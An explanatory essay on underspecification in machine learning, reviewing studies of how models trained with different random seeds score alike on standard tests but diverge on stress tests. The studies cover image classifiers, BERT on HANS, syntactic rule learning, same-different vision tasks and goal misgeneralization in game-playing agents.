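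### Fifty image classifiers

For photographs, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single version already trained on 300 million images. These 30 copies differed in their fine-tuning seed and in how the initial values for fine-tuning were drawn.

The stress tests used two image collections. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary ImageNet test images with artificial damage, here at the most severe level, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

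| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The most quoted figure is the 2.4 points for ResNet-50, which is the standard deviation on pixelated images alone and the largest in the table. *Facing Failure to Generalize*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly gives it as the standard deviation on ImageNet-C as a whole. D'Amour and Heller write that results on some of the damaged sets varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test, but the largest ratio here is a little over 20, so one order of magnitude is more accurate.

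Even so, the spread under pixelation is hard to dismiss. The pixelated test uses the same images as the ordinary one, so a smaller test set can't explain the spread. Under brightness changes, the standard deviation was only two or three times that on the ordinary test.

On ObjectNet, the spread in accuracy was small for ResNet-50, but D'Amour and colleagues found evidence that it was systematic. They compared it with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the models at random. On the ordinary test, the observed spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was much larger than expected by chance (p = 0.002 and below 0.001), which suggests that some models really were better than others.

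Any two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the classes it shares with ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Part of the rise comes from lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two models that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

### Medical images and hospital records

The medical experiments use fewer runs, and their evidence is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial values at that stage. They tested the models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

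AUC varied more across the ten models on the new camera than on the standard test. Scores would be less steady on the new-camera set anyway, because it had only 287 images against 3,712, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance after a statistical adjustment for this (one-sided p = 0.007). Calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often the disease is present, was nearly identical for two of the models on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

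The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten models, again differing only in their initial values at fine-tuning, classified skin conditions. The researchers compared the models' accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than it did overall. To test whether small samples were responsible, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the spread.

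| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out. If there were no real effect anywhere, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about one time in nine. The team calls these results exploratory, and these results alone don't establish that the seed affects how fairly the models treat different skin types.

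The kidney injury experiment comes closer to showing what the models had learned. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They used five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, which reads a record step by step. On the ordinary test, all 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale related to precision and recall.

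Hospital records reflect both a patient's condition and how the hospital works. Most patients have a routine blood panel in the morning, while those whose doctors are worried have extra tests at other hours. To test how much the models relied on such patterns, the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another. The changes reversed far more decisions in one model than in another that differed only in its seed, and most of the reversals affected different patients or moments.

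Another result shows that the data did not force this reliance on the clock. When the researchers trained a new model without the time information, it did equally well on the ordinary test. They call this finding preliminary, but it is better evidence of underspecification than the spread alone, because it shows that a model can get the same score without using the doubtful signal.

### Gender associations in BERT

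In each image experiment that used fine-tuning, all the models started from the same pretrained network. For language, D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

In one task the model scores how similar two sentences are. To measure gender associations, the team took the similarity between "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" and subtracted the similarity between "a man is walking" and the doctor sentence. A model that doesn't link the profession to gender should give a difference near zero. The team repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

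The 100 models were about equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the corresponding gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study of different types of pronoun systems had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type of system.

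Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another. For sentence similarity, the variance of the gender measure between pretraining runs was about 10 times the variance within them, and for pronouns it was about 8 times. Five pretraining runs are too few to describe the full range of outcomes, but they show that fine-tuning a single pretrained model 20 times would have understated it.

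The five pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, which tests both whether a model prefers sensible sentences and whether it prefers stereotyped ones, spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard at the time spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data. A single run of each architecture would therefore not have been enough to rank them reliably.

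### What a weak correlation can show

D'Amour and colleagues also emphasize that a model's ordinary score poorly predicted its results on stress tests. For ResNet-50 and BiT on the damaged images, no correlation was clearly different from zero. Among the BERT models, the rank correlation between task performance and gender association was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The team also fine-tuned the five BERTs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then ran the resulting 100 models on harder tests, including one for a faulty grammatical rule. The reported correlations with ordinary accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 and were highest on sentences with spelling mistakes.

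A developer who trains many copies and keeps the one with the best held-out score probably has no good reason to expect that copy to behave best on unfamiliar inputs. Results on different stress tests were also mostly only weakly related, so robustness is not a single quality that some seeds confer and others don't. A copy that handles pixelation well may be no better than the rest at handling blur.

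Ordinary accuracy may be more closely related to behaviour elsewhere than the measured correlations suggest, because the experiments compare models whose ordinary scores are almost the same by design. On ImageNet, the remaining differences were about as large as randomly scattered errors would produce, and a ranking that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. If only a quarter of the variance in ordinary scores reflected lasting differences between models, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.5. Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, the estimated correlation was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47, and for BiT it was 0.47 and clearly above zero.

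Ordinary test scores are much more informative when the models come from different pipelines. BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ImageNet and on all five stress tests, with a 36-point lead under pixelation. A held-out test can thus be a reasonable way to choose between two methods even when it is a poor way to choose between two runs of the same one.

### Failures that all runs share

Most of what makes these models fail on damaged images is common to all 50 runs. ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images varied widely between runs, but the fall in its average accuracy was much larger, at 56 points, from 75.9% to 19.7%. A run two standard deviations above the average would still have recognised only about a quarter of the pixelated images. Under changed contrast, the average fell by 67 points and the standard deviation was 0.8.

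A failure shared across seeds can come from data that rewards the wrong rule, or from an inductive bias that leads every run to the same poor solution among the many that fit. In the spam filter that starts at zero, for example, every run gives the same answer to (1, 0), although the data allows any answer. Repeating the run with new seeds cannot separate these two causes, so a shared failure doesn't show that the problem is mainly structural, with the seed adding a little variation. Searching for a model that does equally well on the ordinary test and also passes the stress test can separate them. The team did roughly this by removing the time information from the kidney records.

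D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as conservative. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that a pipeline could return, and they expect that changing the optimizer, batch size or data representation would reveal many more. Variation across seeds beyond test noise is good evidence that the data did not determine a behaviour. Agreement across seeds is much weaker evidence that the data did, since the architecture and training method may have determined it instead. Betker observed that his models all came out alike. Because their architectures differed, this is better evidence for the role of data than agreement between seeds would be, but his comparisons were close to an in-distribution test, on which even the two spam filters agree perfectly.

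## Which syntactic rule a run learns

Researchers can see what training data leaves undetermined more clearly in language than in photographs. They can write down two competing rules in advance, construct sentences on which the rules give different answers, and see which rule each run follows.

### Three shortcuts and a test for them

The best-known experiment of this kind uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each one sentence long, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 392,702 crowdsourced pairs from several genres of text.

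McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models could get most of these labels right without working out what the sentences mean. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they described three shortcuts, or heuristics, and built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect their use.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | A pair on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
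| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. A model that relies on lexical overlap alone would get all three pairs wrong.

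Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. For the subsequence heuristic the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent heuristic they were 1,004 and 58. Of the 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation. Getting all 261 wrong would lower a model's training accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points. The data does favour the right rule, but about as weakly as in the spam filter example, where one email in a thousand was informative.

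HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The heuristics give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on the first half, but mostly scored below 10% on the second. Online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants were about equally accurate on both halves, so sentence difficulty doesn't explain why the models failed only on the second.

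### A hundred copies of BERT

One of the four models, BERT, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". A reader might have concluded that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot tell who did what to whom.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to find out how much such a result depends on the run. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the training set three times. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

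On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of the pairs, so two copies could have disagreed on as many as 32%, but they disagreed on only 6.9% on average. The image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained from scratch came much closer to their maximum possible disagreement. The shared pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference, although the tasks differ too.

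On HANS, all the copies did well where the heuristics give the right answer, with no category average below 93%. The table shows their percentage accuracy where the heuristics give the wrong answer. The first five rows are the five kinds of lexical overlap pair.

| Type of pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
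| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| With a conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| All subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| All constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Each of the first five rows uses 1,000 test pairs, so the random choice of sentences would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points. Most of the spread therefore comes from the models. The earlier score of 0% on swapped pairs was possible but not typical for BERT, and another seed could have produced 66%.

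McCoy and colleagues describe performance as reasonably consistent outside the lexical overlap category, but the category averages hide some exceptions. In one type of constituent pair, the premise begins with a clause such as "Unless the senators ran" and the hypothesis states that the senators ran. Accuracy on this type ranged from 14% to 70%. By contrast, every copy failed almost completely on passive pairs.

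None of the 100 copies reliably applied the correct rule to the lexical overlap pairs, and the best scored only 55%. Every copy relied on the shortcut to some extent, but the seed affected how heavily and on which kinds of sentence. The experiment held BERT's pretraining fixed, and the team expected more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

The copies differ internally even on ordinary sentences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) measured how far each copy's internal responses to MNLI sentences were from those of the copy that did best on the lexical overlap pairs. Copies with more distant responses tended to score further below it on HANS, with average rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 for the three main distance measures. A developer might therefore detect some hidden differences without having the right stress test.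 Among 100 smaller BERTs that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, however, the correlations with accuracy on tests of antonyms and numerical reasoning were only 0.03 to 0.24.

### Heuristics and basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues asked whether copies with different heuristics lie in different basins of the loss. They applied Frankle and colleagues' barrier test to pairs of the same 100 BERTs. Earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a basin, but some pairs of these text classifiers had large barriers between them.

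That test compares the loss along the line between two models with the loss at its ends, so it can miss a hump between two dips. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends and passes through 0.30, 0.45 and 0.30 on the way. It never rises above the ends, so the barrier is zero, although a hump of 0.15 separates the two low points. The team therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier between any two points on the line:

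CG(W₁, W₂) = max over A, B on the line from W₁ to W₂ of barrier(A, B)

Grouping the models by this measure on ordinary MNLI data put 12 of the 100 in a separate cluster. These 12 averaged 9.6% on the HANS lexical overlap pairs, against 30.1% for the rest, and the best of them reached only about 16%. They behaved much as if a sentence were an unordered collection of words. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure, but they still lacked a correct understanding of the task. They tended to rely on the constituent heuristic, a more sophisticated shortcut that requires some knowledge of structure.

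The averages and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report imply that the two clusters account for only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores between runs. Most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster, where the standard deviation was 11 points.

The larger cluster also had higher ordinary accuracy, 84.4% against 83.9%. The gap is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so the 12 models in the smaller cluster may be slightly worse in general. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the ordinary score separated the two clusters more clearly than the stress test did. On a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of the 48 models fell outside the main cluster. The link between basins and heuristics is best supported for MNLI, where the stress test separated the clusters better than ordinary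 accuracy did.

Longer training would probably not have made all the runs behave alike, because a seed can lead a run into a basin that ordinary further training doesn't get it out of. Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question models through fine-tuning and found that those near the middle of either cluster moved further into it, but some near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one.

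### Two rules for forming a question

In a small artificial language, researchers can control exactly how much evidence the data contains for each rule, which nobody did for MNLI. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, used such a language to study how networks learn to turn statements into questions, for example "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?"

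Two rules can turn a simple statement into the correct question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "can" or "will") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for a statement such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle". The hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" The training data contained no questions formed from sentences like this.

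The team trained 1,200 recurrent networks, 100 for each combination of six architectures and two versions of the language, varying the initial weights. Only one architecture had a strong bias toward the hierarchical rule, and results within an architecture often varied considerably. In one architecture, most networks did badly on the test sentences, but one got almost all of them right. In the second version of the language, auxiliaries such as "do" and "does" agreed with their subjects, which provided an extra clue to sentence structure. With this clue, all six architectures became significantly more likely to pick the main auxiliary.

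McCoy, Min and Linzen describe two other studies from 2018 that found similar variation on artificial tasks. Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on one harder test their scores ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining lookup tables. Only a few generalised by combining what they had learned.

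These studies deliberately left certain kinds of example out of their training sets. MNLI has no such deliberate gaps, so the results from the 100 BERTs extend the finding to natural text. The artificial tasks are better suited to explaining the finding, because a researcher can change one property of the data and count how many seeds learn each rule.

### Which sentences favour which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch on question formation and tense inflection, with 50 seeds per condition in their main experiments. In tense inflection, the model rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", because the verb agrees with "zebra". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "peacocks", and gives "smile".

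In the training examples for both tasks, the two rules always give the same answer. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. On out-of-distribution sentences where the rules differ, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The team suspected that center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, would favour the hierarchical rule. To predict "are" in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", a model has to connect the verb to "keys" across the interruption. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, so a model can often rely on neighbouring words.

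Center-embedded sentences would reveal the correct rule if they appeared in the question examples, so the team left them out and varied only the statements in a separate task, where the model copies a statement. When none of these statements were center-embedded, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all of them were, the models strongly favoured that rule.

A model can fail to learn the hierarchical rule without learning the linear one. Models that copied only right-branching statements scored about 25% on the out-of-distribution questions, the level of random guessing, so they had learned neither rule. When 1% of the statements were center-embedded, the models consistently scored 0%, which means they applied the linear rule. Adding 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise center-embedded set sharply reduced the chance of hierarchical generalisation.

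Tense inflection showed a more gradual pattern. Its main training examples can include center-embedded sentences without revealing the rule, as long as the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. When 5% of the sentences were center-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on center-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, most runs came to succeed on both.

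### When two rules compete

Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence produced the largest differences between seeds. Qin and colleagues trained question-formation models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, varying the proportion of center-embedded and right-branching statements. Some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between high and low accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions. To measure this instability, the team tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation:

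TV = (1/|T|) · sum over t in T of |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|

Here Acc(t) is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints, about 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. If accuracy alternated between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint, TV would be 0.6. If it switched once from 0% to 100%, TV would be about 0.007. TV is therefore much higher for a run that never settles on a rule than for one that changes rule once.

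Stable runs ended at about 0% or 100% in every mixture. For example, when right-branching statements made up 10% of the total, stable runs with different seeds formed two clusters, one for each rule. The unstable runs were spread across the range between them. Results pooled across seeds can therefore look continuous even when the stable runs fall into two distinct groups.

These differences and swings did not appear on in-distribution data, where loss and accuracy were stable during training and consistent across seeds. On the original question-formation data, all the runs scored 0% on the out-of-distribution questions when the training loss levelled off, so they had all learned the linear rule first. They diverged later, and many swung widely in accuracy. Some runs were still unstable at the end of training, even though the learning rate had fallen steadily.

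For a given architecture and training method, the composition of the data determines the odds of each rule, and the seed determines which one a stable run learns. Near the extremes of composition, the odds can be so lopsided that the seed hardly matters, as when all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. With mixed data, a developer can't determine which rule a particular model follows from the exact composition of the training set alone. In an unstable run, the rule also depends on the step at which training stops.

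The variety of the training sentences matters as well as their type. The team measured diversity by counting the distinct syntax trees among the statements, where a syntax tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. With only center-embedded statements, the results fell into three ranges:

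- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the models did not learn a general rule.
- With roughly 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable and seeds gave inconsistent results.
- With 50 or more trees, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

Models trained on a single tree memorised a pattern. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with the same or a similar structure and guessed at random on very different ones. The same three ranges appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and the diversity of the rest varied, but here the models with the most diverse data learned the linear rule. More diverse data made models more likely to learn a general rule, and the proportion of center-embedded sentences determined which rule they tended to learn.

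These experiments used a 72-word vocabulary and models with four or six layers, and Qin and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. The 100 BERTs also did not form the same two clear clusters. Their scores on the lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, and none of them mastered the correct rule. Competition between shortcuts could plausibly explain that spread, but nobody has controlled MNLI's contents closely enough to confirm it.

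### Better data or stronger biases

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the 100 BERTs differ because the loss has many local minima (points from which every small change raises the loss) that such a model is equally likely to reach. They mainly propose using models with stronger inductive biases, and point out that people tend to arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences as children. As an alternative, they suggest training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena.

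The HANS paper had already provided good evidence for the alternative. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new examples with the same structures as HANS to MNLI, making it about 8% larger. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for one that had no access to word order and still failed where word order was essential. For the other architectures, the lack of evidence in MNLI had been a large part of the problem.

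The extra examples helped less with sentence types that the team had left out. BERT handled some of these correctly, but it scored 0% on passive pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis. The added data still included many passive pairs without entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. The experiment measured the improvement in accuracy but didn't test whether runs with different seeds became more alike.

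The center-embedded statements in *Sometimes I am a Tree* had a less direct effect than HANS-like examples do. A HANS-like example contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that uses the heuristic has a higher training loss. The model only has to copy the center-embedded statements, so it could in principle copy them all perfectly and still follow the linear rule for questions, moving the first auxiliary. Since the training data still permits both question rules, but training with these statements usually leads to the hierarchical one, the statements must be working through the inductive bias of the architecture and training method.

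Architecture can change which rule a network tends to learn, even when the data stays the same. In the walrus experiments, one type of recurrent network moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. With attention, which gives the network access to its earlier processing steps, the same type strongly favored moving the main auxiliary. The odds of each rule depend on both the data and the network's inductive bias.

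When developers know which shortcut they want to prevent, changing the data is probably more practical than strengthening the model's inductive bias, because they can write examples on which the shortcut fails. A stronger inductive bias could in principle help with shortcuts nobody has thought of, but only if it favours the right solutions. Small changes to the data can also make runs less alike. If every run learns the wrong rule, adding some evidence for the right one may raise average accuracy by producing a mixture of runs that learn the right rule, runs that learn the wrong one and runs that are unstable.

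A comparison with RoBERTa suggests that pretraining can help too. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different training settings. Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned RoBERTa models did significantly better than BERT models on the lexical overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. What a model learned in pretraining acts as an inductive bias during fine-tuning, but that bias comes largely from the pretraining text, so in the pipeline as a whole it is also an effect of data.

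## Visual shortcuts and the goals of game-playing agents

In image models too, pretraining can put a general rule within reach without ensuring that every fine-tuning run learns it.

### Same or different

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. They started from two CLIP models pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures. One was a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer (ViT), which can compare any two patches of a picture directly. They fine-tuned each model on 6,400 pictures of one kind, such as squiggles or handwritten characters, then tested it on unseen objects of that kind and of three other kinds. They chose the training settings by in-distribution accuracy, then ran each configuration with five seeds.

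The table gives median accuracy in per cent for three configurations. Guessing would score 50.

| Model and fine-tuning pictures | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50, characters | 82.1 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| ViT, photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The configurations in the first two rows generalised best, but their medians don't show how much the runs differed. Four of the five ViT runs scored nearly 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of picture, and the fifth did much worse on all three. Three of the five ResNet runs scored above 80% on every unfamiliar kind, and the other two did much worse on each, so each ResNet median is the lowest score among the three good runs. No other configuration had such a gap between runs on all three unfamiliar kinds, though some had one on one or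 two.

Five runs can show that a poor outcome is possible, but not how common it is. One poor run in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Five runs are also weak evidence for two separate clusters rather than one wide spread.

Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the split to batch order, which they say was the only thing that varied, since every run began from the same pretrained weights. But they also added a new linear classifier to each model, and its starting weights would normally depend on the seed. Even if only the order varied, this would not show that some orders are better than others for learning the rule. Summers and Dinneen's one-weight experiment suggests that almost any small disturbance might have split the runs in the same way.

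The typical run had a clear bias on other questions that the training pictures left open. In the coloured-shapes set, two objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so comparing any one of these gave the right label. A ViT fine-tuned on this set called two objects "same" 89% of the time when they shared colour and texture but not shape. When the team painted all the training objects grey, which removed colour and texture and left only shape to compare, the figure fell to 2%.

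The good runs also had weaknesses. The squiggle-trained ViT tended to treat an object and its mirror image as the same, and when the "different" pairs were mirror images, its median accuracy on characters fell from 97.7% to 51.6%. On an outside test made of mirrored lines, all five runs got some of the same pictures wrong. The team suspects that pretraining taught the model to ignore reflection, because flipping pictures is a common form of data augmentation. If so, fine-tuning with a new seed probably would not remove the fault.

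### Goals that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R:

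p_agt(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. The second, p_dev(τ), is a similar sum over fixed policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new setting is low but p_agt(τ) is higher on average than p_dev(τ). The sums quickly become too large to compute, so the team calculated them only for a small grid world and judged the agents in video games by their behaviour.

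In CoinRun, one of these games, the agent starts on the left of a level and earns reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

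In a second game, a mouse moves through a maze with a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the line, which ends the episode. An agent that heads for yellow things and an agent that heads for lines therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. To find out which rule the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They describe the misgeneralization in all their games as consistent across several training seeds.

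### A thousand maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original maze. The agent saw a shrunken version of the picture, in which lines disappeared about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

They built a simpler 5×5 maze in which a human viewer could always see both objects in the shrunken picture. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. They measured preference as the share of episodes in which an agent reached a given object first. Since an agent stepped on an invisible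 object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. Most then strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Someone who tested only a handful of seeds, and only with the red line, could easily have concluded that retraining with a different seed made no difference.

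The likely explanation is how the agents receive colour. Each picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a plain black background, the objects appear in these grids as follows.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
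| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

An agent can learn the task from either the red grid or the green one. If it uses only red, it can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour to shape. If it uses only green, it sees both objects and may choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

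This explanation accounts for much, but not all, of the variation. An agent's preference between the red and green lines explained 56% of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

The finding also means that some of the apparent differences in goals between seeds may be differences in perception. An agent that can't see the red line hasn't chosen the gem over it, but a definition of goals based on behaviour alone can't easily separate the two cases. A developer who wanted an agent that collects lines would get much the same result in either case.

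The seed in this study set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the agents trained on different samples from the same maze generator rather than on identical data. In reinforcement learning, an agent's moves also affect what it sees next, so even a fixed set of mazes would not give every run the same experience. The study is good evidence that a fixed training procedure can produce different preferences, but weaker evidence about runs trained on exactly the same data.

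The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Some behaviours were very rare. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

The researchers searched the results for oddities, so finding some isn't surprising. But each test used 1,000 mazes, so chance in the choice of mazes can't explain a strong preference. Such behaviour is also easy to miss. If one run in 500 has it, a developer who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of never seeing it.

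### When every run takes the same shortcut

Runs can also agree closely on a rule that ignores much of the useful information in the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label and differ only in how simple they are. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above a cut-off and all negative ones below it, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

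One dataset joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every picture in one class had a zero and a car, and every picture in the other had a one and a truck. To find out which half a network used, the team shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test pictures. For all four architectures they tried, shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance and shuffling the photographs had no effect, although one architecture could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

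In another dataset, the networks still relied on the simple feature even though it could predict only 95% of labels and each of the complex features could predict all of them. They scored 94% to 95% on the ordinary test but got 98% or more of the training examples right, probably by memorising exceptions. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

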